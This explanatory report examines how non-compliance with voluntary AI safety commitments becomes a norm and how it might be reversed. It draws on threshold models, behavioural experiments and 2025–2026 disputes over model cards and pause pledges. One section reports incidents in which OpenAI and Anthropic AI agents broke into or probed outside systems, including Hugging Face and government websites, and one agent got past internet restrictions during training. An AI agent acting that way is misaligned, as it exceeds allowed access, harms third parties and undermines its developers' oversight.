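# Restoring voluntary compliance among AI developers after non-compliance has become the norm

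## How non-compliance becomes a norm

Voluntary compliance means doing what one has publicly promised, or what one's peers expect, when no law requires it. Much of the safety practice at the companies building the most capable AI systems is voluntary. These developers promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish the results, report failures and hold back models that proved too risky. Several have since dropped or weakened some of these practices. Airlines, sponsors of clinical trials and chemical manufacturers have had similar trouble keeping their commitments.

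Once most of a group has dropped a practice, each member can cite the others' conduct as a reason not to resume it. That reason can outlast whatever caused the first lapses, which makes compliance harder to restore. For example, a firm may stop publishing its test results during a six-month staff shortage, then not resume when it has the staff again because no other firm still publishes its own.

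### Breach, condemned breach and norm

Suppose five firms have promised to publish a report of safety tests with each new product. In an isolated breach, one firm skips a report while the others publish theirs, and everyone, probably including that firm's own staff, thinks the omission needs explaining. In a widespread breach that is still condemned, most firms skip their reports, but people in the industry believe firms should publish them, and a firm that doesn't can expect criticism. Non-compliance has become a norm when most firms skip their reports, expect their rivals to do the same, and expect little blame for it.

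An outsider cannot tell whether non-compliance is condemned or has become a norm just by counting missing reports or asking people for their private opinions. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a culture where bribery is common and tolerated, even though it is illegal and many people personally reject corruption. She argues that knowing someone there condemns bribery probably does not help predict whether that person will pay a bribe. A better prediction would have to include what the person believes about everyone else.

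### Two kinds of expectation

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book, Bicchieri defines a social norm using two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group will do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that others may punish or reward them. An actor who complies only if it expects enough others to comply is a conditional complier.

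Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Bicchieri distinguishes people who would follow a rule under the right conditions from people who believe those conditions hold now. The second group can disappear without the first getting any smaller. If disclosure has collapsed in this way, developers have changed their expectations of what others will do, not their opinion of disclosure, so a campaign to persuade them that disclosure is good would address the wrong belief.

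She illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently. Mutual cooperation is best, followed by mutual defection, then exploiting the other player, then being exploited. Two players with this ranking have two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither gains by changing their choice alone. They can both cooperate or both defect, and either outcome confirms what each player expected. Seeing everyone defect is therefore poor evidence that everyone is selfish.

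The phrase "norm of non-compliance" is looser than Bicchieri's usage, because it can apply even when nobody thinks firms have a duty to stay silent. *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (Fehr and Schurtenberger, 2018) defines a norm differently, as a commonly known standard of how group members ought to behave, whatever they actually do. By that definition, when a breach is condemned, the norm still exists but has been violated, while in a norm of non-compliance the shared belief that firms ought to comply has eroded. This definition makes the two states easier to tell apart, but Bicchieri's seems better at explaining why condemnation alone often fails to restore compliance.

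Non-compliance that people disapprove of is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, Kölle and Quercia (2021) had groups of four play a public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Each token contributed therefore returned only half a token to the player who gave it, but two tokens to the group as a whole. Participants who did not play judged how appropriate each contribution was and guessed what the players would do. They rated giving everything as most appropriate, but correctly predicted that players would give about half.

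That state may not last, though. In another version of the game, players could base their contribution on what the others gave, and the judges rated matching the others as the most appropriate choice at every level, including when the others gave little. So when people see others breaching a rule, they can come to condemn the breach less, and their condemnation is the main thing that separates this state from a norm of non-compliance.

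### How many people comply conditionally

How much this matters in practice depends on how common conditional compliers are. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) measured this with 140 students in Zurich, again in groups of four with 20 tokens each. A player who contributed *g* tokens earned 20 − *g* plus 0.4 times the group's total contribution, so contributing a token left the player 0.6 tokens worse off but earned the group 1.6 tokens in total. Players stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20, and the experimenters paid some of them according to these answers. 55% of players were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing whatever the others gave, 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted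 no pattern.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, with the groups reshuffled each time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. In simulations by Fischbacher and Gächter, free riders sped up the decline but were not necessary for it. Most conditional cooperators are imperfect, meaning that they give somewhat less than they expect from others. Averaged over all players, the tables give a contribution of about 0.96 tokens plus 0.43 times what the others give. A group made up of such average players has no free riders. If they start at 8 tokens, roughly where the real groups began, and each expects the last round's average to repeat, they give about 4.4 tokens in the next round, then 2.8, and settle near 1.7. Real contributions fell more slowly, because players only partly revised their expectations after each disappointment.

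Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied a simpler yes-or-no choice in online experiments with 14,034 participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red light, having been told that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost about half of the possible earnings, nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. In one experiment, 159 participants said whether they would wait if a given share of others did. About 20% would always wait, 34% never would, and 31% would wait once the share of others waiting passed a level that differed from person to person. The remaining 15% gave answers that followed no consistent direction.

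Rule-breaking spread more readily than compliance. Seeing others obey the rule at the light raised participants' obedience slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about eight percentage points. Obedience fell to 55% among participants who saw six rule-breakers, compared with 77% among those who saw nobody. In a further test with 490 participants, seeing others break the rule did not change how people viewed obedience, but it made violations seem less inappropriate. This fits the erosion of blame suggested by the results of the public goods game.

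These participants were individuals playing for small sums, and more than half of them obeyed a pointless rule even among rule-breakers, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for companies. The idea of a threshold does apply to companies, because it requires no particular psychology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines an actor's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that actor does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. A firm can have a threshold for purely commercial reasons. If it alone publishes unflattering test results, it gives critics and competitors material to use against it, but if nearly every firm publishes, staying silent attracts attention.

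### Five firms

The same five firms, labelled A to E, decide simultaneously each round whether to disclose, based on who disclosed in the previous round. Each has a threshold of three, meaning that it discloses only if at least three of its four rivals did. At the start all five disclose, so each sees four disclosing rivals, one more than it needs. A lapse by a single firm therefore does no lasting harm, because the other four still see three disclosing rivals each and continue. The firm that lapsed rejoins them once its trouble is over.

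Now suppose A and B both stop disclosing for a temporary reason, such as a staff shortage. C, D and E each see only two rivals disclosing, which is below their threshold, so they stop in the next round. When the shortage ends, A and B would gladly disclose under the old conditions, but by then none of the five sees any rival disclosing, so none ever resumes. Their preferences haven't changed, and each objects to disclosing only because the others don't disclose. Even a one-round shortage would be enough to cause this, because A and B would resume just as C, D and E stopped, and would then stop again because each would see only the other disclosing.

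Suppose A, B and C agree to resume disclosure together. Each sees only two rivals disclosing, one fewer than it needs, and stops in the next round. D and E, having seen three, start disclosing just as the others stop. Each then sees only one rival disclosing and stops too, so by the third round nobody discloses. If four firms resume together instead, each sees three rivals disclosing and continues. The fifth sees four and joins, and all five keep disclosing from then on.

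The three fail narrowly, because they are willing to quit. If A, B and C had committed to publishing for two rounds whatever happened, D and E would have joined in the second, and every firm would have seen four disclosing rivals from then on. The extra round of unconditional disclosure would have had the same effect as adding a fourth firm.

Results change again when the firms differ from one another. Granovetter gives the example of a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins prompts the next, until everyone is rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots.

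The same thing happens on a small scale among the firms. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 and none is disclosing, the firm with threshold 0 starts regardless of its rivals. The firm that needs one other discloser follows, and then the firm that needs two. With three firms disclosing, the last two join at the same time, so all five disclose.

Several other sets of thresholds look about as promising and fail:

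| Thresholds of the five firms | Average threshold | Firms that end up disclosing, starting from none |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The firms in the last row are the most willing on average, but none of them discloses because each waits for another to go first. If any one of them disclosed for a single round, the rest would follow. In the second row, one firm always discloses and nobody follows, so an unconditional discloser does not guarantee recovery. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach a whole group. At every level of participation *L*, from zero to one short of the full group, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or lower. The set 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 fails at *L* =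 1 because only one firm has a threshold of 1 or lower and the condition requires two.

### What the example assumes

Firms can largely see whether their rivals disclose, since a report is either public or it isn't, although they may find it hard to judge how thorough the tests behind it were. Incident reporting is much harder to observe, because a firm that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have kept them quiet. Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour survive longer, because people do not notice how many others have stopped following them, and then decay very quickly once the extent of the deviance becomes public. Hidden conduct would presumably slow a recovery too, since a firm that quietly resumes good practice does not change what its rivals expect.

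The example also treats thresholds as fixed and exact. Macy and Evtushenko instead give each actor a probability of acting that rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes the actor's threshold. A little randomness can get a stalled group acting, because eventually someone moves early and others follow. But this effect is much stronger in larger groups, so five firms should probably not count on it. Thresholds might also change during a lapse. Gächter and colleagues found that participants who had watched others break the rule were more likely to break it later, when they were alone again. If firms react similarly, a long lapse would be harder to reverse than a short one.

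Finally, the firms look only at how many rivals comply. They ignore blame, which does influence real people. In the traffic-light experiments, willingness to wait rose from 35% to 56% as the share of people said to disapprove of violations went from the lowest fifth to the highest. The firms also treat all rivals as equal, whereas a real company may care far more about its closest competitor than about the other three. And they respond only to how many rivals disclosed in the last round. A real firm might return to disclosure first because it expected the others to follow, which is plausible in a market of only five firms.

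## What AI developers promised and stopped doing, 2023 to 2026

AI developers made their main joint safety promises at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many also wrote their own safety policies. Together, these documents cover publishing test results, sharing information about risks, and holding back models that cross a danger threshold. Developers have kept some kinds of promises much better than others.

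### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the text OpenAI republished, each company commits to publish a report on every significant new model within the agreement's scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

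The commitment on sharing information is weaker. Companies agreed only to "work toward" telling one another and governments about risks and dangerous capabilities, and to join a forum for doing so. They did not promise to tell the public when something went wrong, or to stop developing a model that proved too dangerous.

Later disputes were often about the agreement's scope. The July 2023 text covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company releasing the second-best model in the world arguably did not have to report on it. When the September signatories joined, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version sets a deadline for the report.

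At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 AI developers had promised to hold back dangerous models. They included xAI and Mistral, which had not signed the White House commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each developer promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in early 2025. If it could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The developers also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks.

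Under these promises, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve", as long as the company explains the change publicly. This provision applies to the paragraph containing the promise not to deploy, so it is debatable whether a company that withdraws that promise and publicly explains why has broken its word.

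The companies added some detail in their own frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that every framework it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research (METR, 2025). Developers promise to test whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to protect it more tightly against theft and add safeguards before deploying it.

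### How researchers scored compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They looked for public evidence on each indicator for all 16 signatories. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst, with 13%. Two of the researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76%.

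A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from the reports on new models, the companies had never promised to document their compliance in public. Some scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce any.

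The 53% average is also misleading for most purposes because it combines two groups with very different scores. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the leading US developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving a US government institute access to their models. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before the best-known lapses, so the study is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of decline.

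*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of decline. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The 2024 average was also unusually high because the researchers had required companies to submit reports that year, and many published new information in them. In 2025 six of the 13 did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

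Comparing each company with its own earlier score at least removes the effect of the newcomers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the same team, reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Given the new indicators, the changes for Google, Anthropic and Amazon are probably too small to mean much.

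Most of the index covers matters other than safety tests, including training data, computing power and economic effects. Wan and colleagues found that companies still tended to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to reproduce them. The index therefore doesn't show that developers had stopped reporting safety tests. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the index's scores.

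The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies much more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each of the top three scored highest on information sharing, with a B+ or B−, and lowest on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

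The institute campaigns on this subject and intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concern about advanced AI. The reviewers chose their own weights when grading, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models for others to adapt. The grades are best read as the opinion of a well-informed but worried panel. The reviewers' finding that four leading companies had weakened their pause pledges is easier to check because it concerns published policies.

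### Four disputed releases in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this omission with the White House and Seoul commitments and a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in 2023. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation, saying that Google considered the release experimental.

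PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* dates the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 April 2025, 22 days after the model's release. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them, and appears to have published a longer report in late June. The company told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

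The dispute continued into August, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. This answered the question about outside testing but not the complaint about timing. Google's defence has some support, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. The "experimental" label is a weaker excuse, because anyone could use the model. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, which would include publicly available models labelled "experimental".

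Meta's Llama 4, released the same spring, did have a model card. Nolan described it as roughly as brief and limited as Google's, and Stanford HAI noted that Meta published no technical report, the longer document in which developers often explain how they built and tested a model. Neither account quotes an explanation from Meta. The White House text specifies what a report should contain but not its length, so a thin report is harder to call a breach than a missing one.

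OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the exemption seems consistent with the scope of the White House agreement and with the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But OpenAI normally published a card with its models, and it advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of them at programming. This seems more like a departure from a practice others had come to expect than a broken promise.

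The omission at xAI was more serious. The company released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's product page *Grok 4*. Eight days later, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) found no system card, and xAI did not answer questions about whether there would be one. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments but was bound by its Seoul promise to report on its models, and Grok 4 was its most advanced.

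xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. That is the date of the last update, so xAI may have published a version somewhat earlier. Critics who wrote in July that there was no report were right at the time, but over a longer period the lapse looks more like Google's. Customers still had to do without xAI's results for the first weeks. Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered directly, with lower scores on safety and on resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

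### Crossing a threshold and rewriting one

A developer can publish all the results it promised and still not act on them. In 2025 xAI adopted a risk framework under which a model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. The following week, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card showed a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. That may be a reasonable judgement about the risk, but a threshold adds little to the company's judgement if the company can set it aside whenever it judges the risk acceptable.

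Other developers changed their policies before any such conflict arose. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as they approached danger thresholds. Some cited "competitor-contingent conditions", which let a developer relax a safeguard if its rivals lack a comparable one.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds, to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

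Anthropic went further by dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. The Future of Life Institute called the change a "walk-back" and recommended that Anthropic reverse it, but still ranked the company first.

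Anthropic's argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops, it may lose its influence over how others build the technology. A company that openly states its conditions is also more honest than one that makes an unconditional promise it expects to break. However, any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning, and most developers probably think this about themselves.

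The two kinds of clause connect companies in different ways. Suppose firms A and B each reserve the right to drop a safeguard if the other releases a comparable model without it. A releases one such model without the safeguard, perhaps because it has misjudged the risk. B may now drop its own safeguard, and once it does, A's clause lets A continue without one even after discovering its mistake. Both firms are following their policies, and neither policy requires either firm to restore its safeguard first. The five firms in the earlier threshold example were stuck in the same way, but here the firms have written their conditions down.

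A clause that requires a firm to pause only if it has a significant lead can fail even if no firm relaxes its commitments. At most one firm can be significantly ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, the duty to pause would bind at most one of them at a time. In a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks, it would bind none.

Conditional promises could in principle also help restore a safeguard. If two companies had each promised to reinstate it as soon as the other did, either could restart knowing that the other was committed to follow. The clauses described here permit a company to relax its safeguards when others do, but don't require it to tighten them again if the others reverse course.

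### When the 2026 incidents became public

Developers promised much less about incidents than about tests, and in 2026 there were serious incidents to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into or probed outside systems.

The worst case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covered Anthropic's first disclosure, and Reuters (September 2026) reported another. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India (both September 2026) reported the two remaining OpenAI cases.

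| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public, and through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI published its full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July |
| A fourth hacking incident at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, early September |
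| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | Unclear | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could not disclose its role until it knew of it, so the main failure in those first days was slow detection. Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after the first ones occurred. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered them, we cannot say how much of that delay was slow detection and how much was slow reporting. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days.

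Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed most of these cases themselves, which counts in their favour. But the table includes only disclosed incidents, and if a developer doesn't disclose one, outsiders rarely learn of it unless a victim speaks up, as Hugging Face did. So the table can't show what share of incidents companies report, or whether that share is rising.

### Is this a norm of non-compliance?

Some lapses from 2025 and 2026 come much closer than others to a norm of non-compliance, in which most firms skip a practice and expect little blame for it.

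| Kind of lapse | Cases | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Late | OpenAI's Deep Research (weeks) | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (22 days) | The release was experimental; Google kept its commitments |
| | Grok 4 (about six weeks) | xAI did not answer questions, but its adviser said that it had run tests |
| Thin | Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card | A longer report would follow |
| | Llama 4 | |
| Absent | GPT-4.1 | It was not a frontier model |
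| Rewritten | Pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | For some, a pledge should depend on what competitors do |

Grok Code Fast 1 doesn't fit any of these groups, because xAI published the result on time and left its threshold in place.

Most leading developers kept publishing their evaluations, so non-compliance has not become the norm for evaluation disclosure. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) even though it covered only an update to an existing model, and in July 2026 it published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for a set of voice models. After the criticism of Grok 4, xAI published cards as well. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrections to earlier safety results. Thin reporting may be a more lasting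 problem. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities.

Companies that skipped or delayed a report also drew plenty of criticism, some of it from rivals. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's conduct over Grok 4 "reckless". According to Futurism, he acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI too, but considered xAI's worse because the other two companies at least tested their models and documented the findings. The lawmakers who wrote to Google worried that its delay could damage what TIME called the fragile norms promoting safer AI development. These reactions suggest that the critics had not come to accept such conduct.

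Google's excuse was that its report was on the way, and OpenAI's was that its model fell outside the rule. Neither argued that developers have no duty to publish safety tests. A company would have little need of an excuse if it expected no blame, though it might make one just to end an awkward conversation.

Some of this continued publication may no longer be voluntary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated in December, states that it complies with California's new AI transparency law. Cards published after such laws took effect are therefore weaker evidence that developers still feel bound by their promises or by what their peers expect. The late, thin and absent reports of spring and summer 2025 came before xAI's framework and are better evidence about the voluntary norm, which seems to have weakened by then but not disappeared.

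Non-compliance is much closer to being the norm for pause pledges. The four developers that the Future of Life Institute criticised are all leading firms. They changed their policies openly, and some justified the change by pointing to competitors. They did face criticism, but the institute that organised much of it already opposed their plans. "Non-compliance" is a slightly odd word for this, because a company that follows its new, weaker policy is complying with it. Holding these companies to their current policies would therefore not bring back an unconditional duty to pause.

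It is too early to say anything similar about incident reporting. The companies had promised little, and outsiders can't see how many incidents go unreported.

For all three practices, the evidence is weakest on what companies expect of one another. In the experiments on rule-following, researchers could ask participants what they thought others would do, or tell them and observe how they responded. None of the three scorecards measured such beliefs among the people who decide whether to publish a model card or pause a training run. The competitor-contingent clauses are the nearest substitute, because a company has reason to write one only if it thinks there is a real chance that its rivals will go without the safeguard.

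## Experiments in which a bad norm outlived its cause

In the example of the five firms, a staff shortage at two of them led all five to stop disclosing, and they did not resume when the shortage ended. Experiments with people have produced similar results, but for several reasons. The reason matters because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. The contract did not say what would happen to late parents. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice that parents who came ten or more minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, while the other four never charged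 a fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

Ten shekels was about $2.70 at the time. Parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for each child, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75. The weekly counts give these averages:

| Period | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, centres without it |
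|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres that introduced the fine, more than doubling on average, and stayed just as high after the fine ended. With about 34 children per centre, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% of the total to 11%. Most parents were still punctual, so lateness had not become the norm. The experiment does show that a temporary policy's effect on behaviour can outlast the policy, although the researchers followed the centres for only four weeks after the fine ended.

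Gneezy and Rustichini discuss several explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine showed parents how the owner would react to frequent lateness. Before it, for all they knew, she might expel the child. Once she charged a small fine, they could reasonably conclude that she had nothing worse in mind, and cancelling the fine did not make them uncertain again. This would also explain why lateness took three or four weeks to reach its new level, since parents would have tested her reaction a little at a time.

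Another possible explanation is that parents may have first seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, and then, once there was a fine, as a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after week 16, when waiting was free again and parents should have gone back to treating it as a favour. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They have some supporting evidence from a separate experiment with an IQ test, in which participants promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than participants offered nothing per answer.

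The last explanation is closest to the five firms' situation. A teacher has to stay behind just for one child if only one parent is late, but if several are already late, one more adds almost nothing to the burden. Low and high lateness can therefore each sustain themselves, and the fine may have moved parents from low to high.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If parents had learned that the owner was mild, a new owner might have made them cautious again. A new owner would probably not have helped if parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. If each parent was late because others were, getting most of them to arrive on time for a few weeks might have been enough. Gneezy and Rustichini tested none of these remedies. They accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, so the study is a poor argument against penalties in general.

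### A norm that nobody preferred any more

The day-care study does not show what parents wanted or expected. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, had much more control over both. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In every round each student met a random partner, and both chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, and every society settled on it. Over time, more and more students, selected at random, began to earn more from green, until nearly all would have been better off if their whole society had switched to green. Everyone knew how this process worked, so nobody had a good reason to think the others still preferred blue.

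Students paid a penalty when their choice differed from their partner's, and the penalty grew as more of the society chose the other colour. The first person to choose green therefore paid nearly the maximum penalty in almost every round, while someone who waited until most others had changed paid very little.

The researchers predicted the outcome with a threshold model of the kind Granovetter proposed. In their version, a person switches to green when the share of others who have done so reaches

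*f* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + *γ*) × *b*/*p*

Here *b* is the extra amount the person earns from their preferred colour, *p* is the maximum penalty, and *γ* is how many rounds sooner the person thinks the change will happen if they switch. A society's tipping threshold is the value of *f* when *γ* is zero. At that point even people who think they have no influence on others want to switch.

In the baseline condition, the benefit *b* was about 14% of the penalty *p*, which gives a tipping threshold of 43%. To go first, a person needs an *f* of zero or less, so they had to believe that their switch would speed up the change by about six rounds. In another condition, the researchers raised the benefit to 40% of the penalty. This lowered the tipping threshold to 30%, and a person now had to believe that going first would speed up the change by only 1.5 rounds. Under the researchers' estimates of how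 *γ* varied, about one person in 100 would have been confident enough to go first in the baseline, compared with more than half when the benefit was higher. A moderate change in incentives could therefore make success almost certain in a group that would otherwise almost certainly fail to change. In the model, the dividing line between these outcomes was a tipping threshold of about 35%.

Six societies took part in each condition:

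| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
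| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions (96%), and it did about as well on societies whose data the researchers had not used to fit it. But the 96% figure leaves out the other 30 societies. All of them had a tipping threshold of 43%, at which the baseline societies never changed, yet 16 of the 30 changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to higher values of *γ*, which they inferred from the choices they were trying to explain. Someone who knew only the costs and benefits would have predicted many of these societies wrongly, and an outsider trying to forecast what firms will do usually knows even less.

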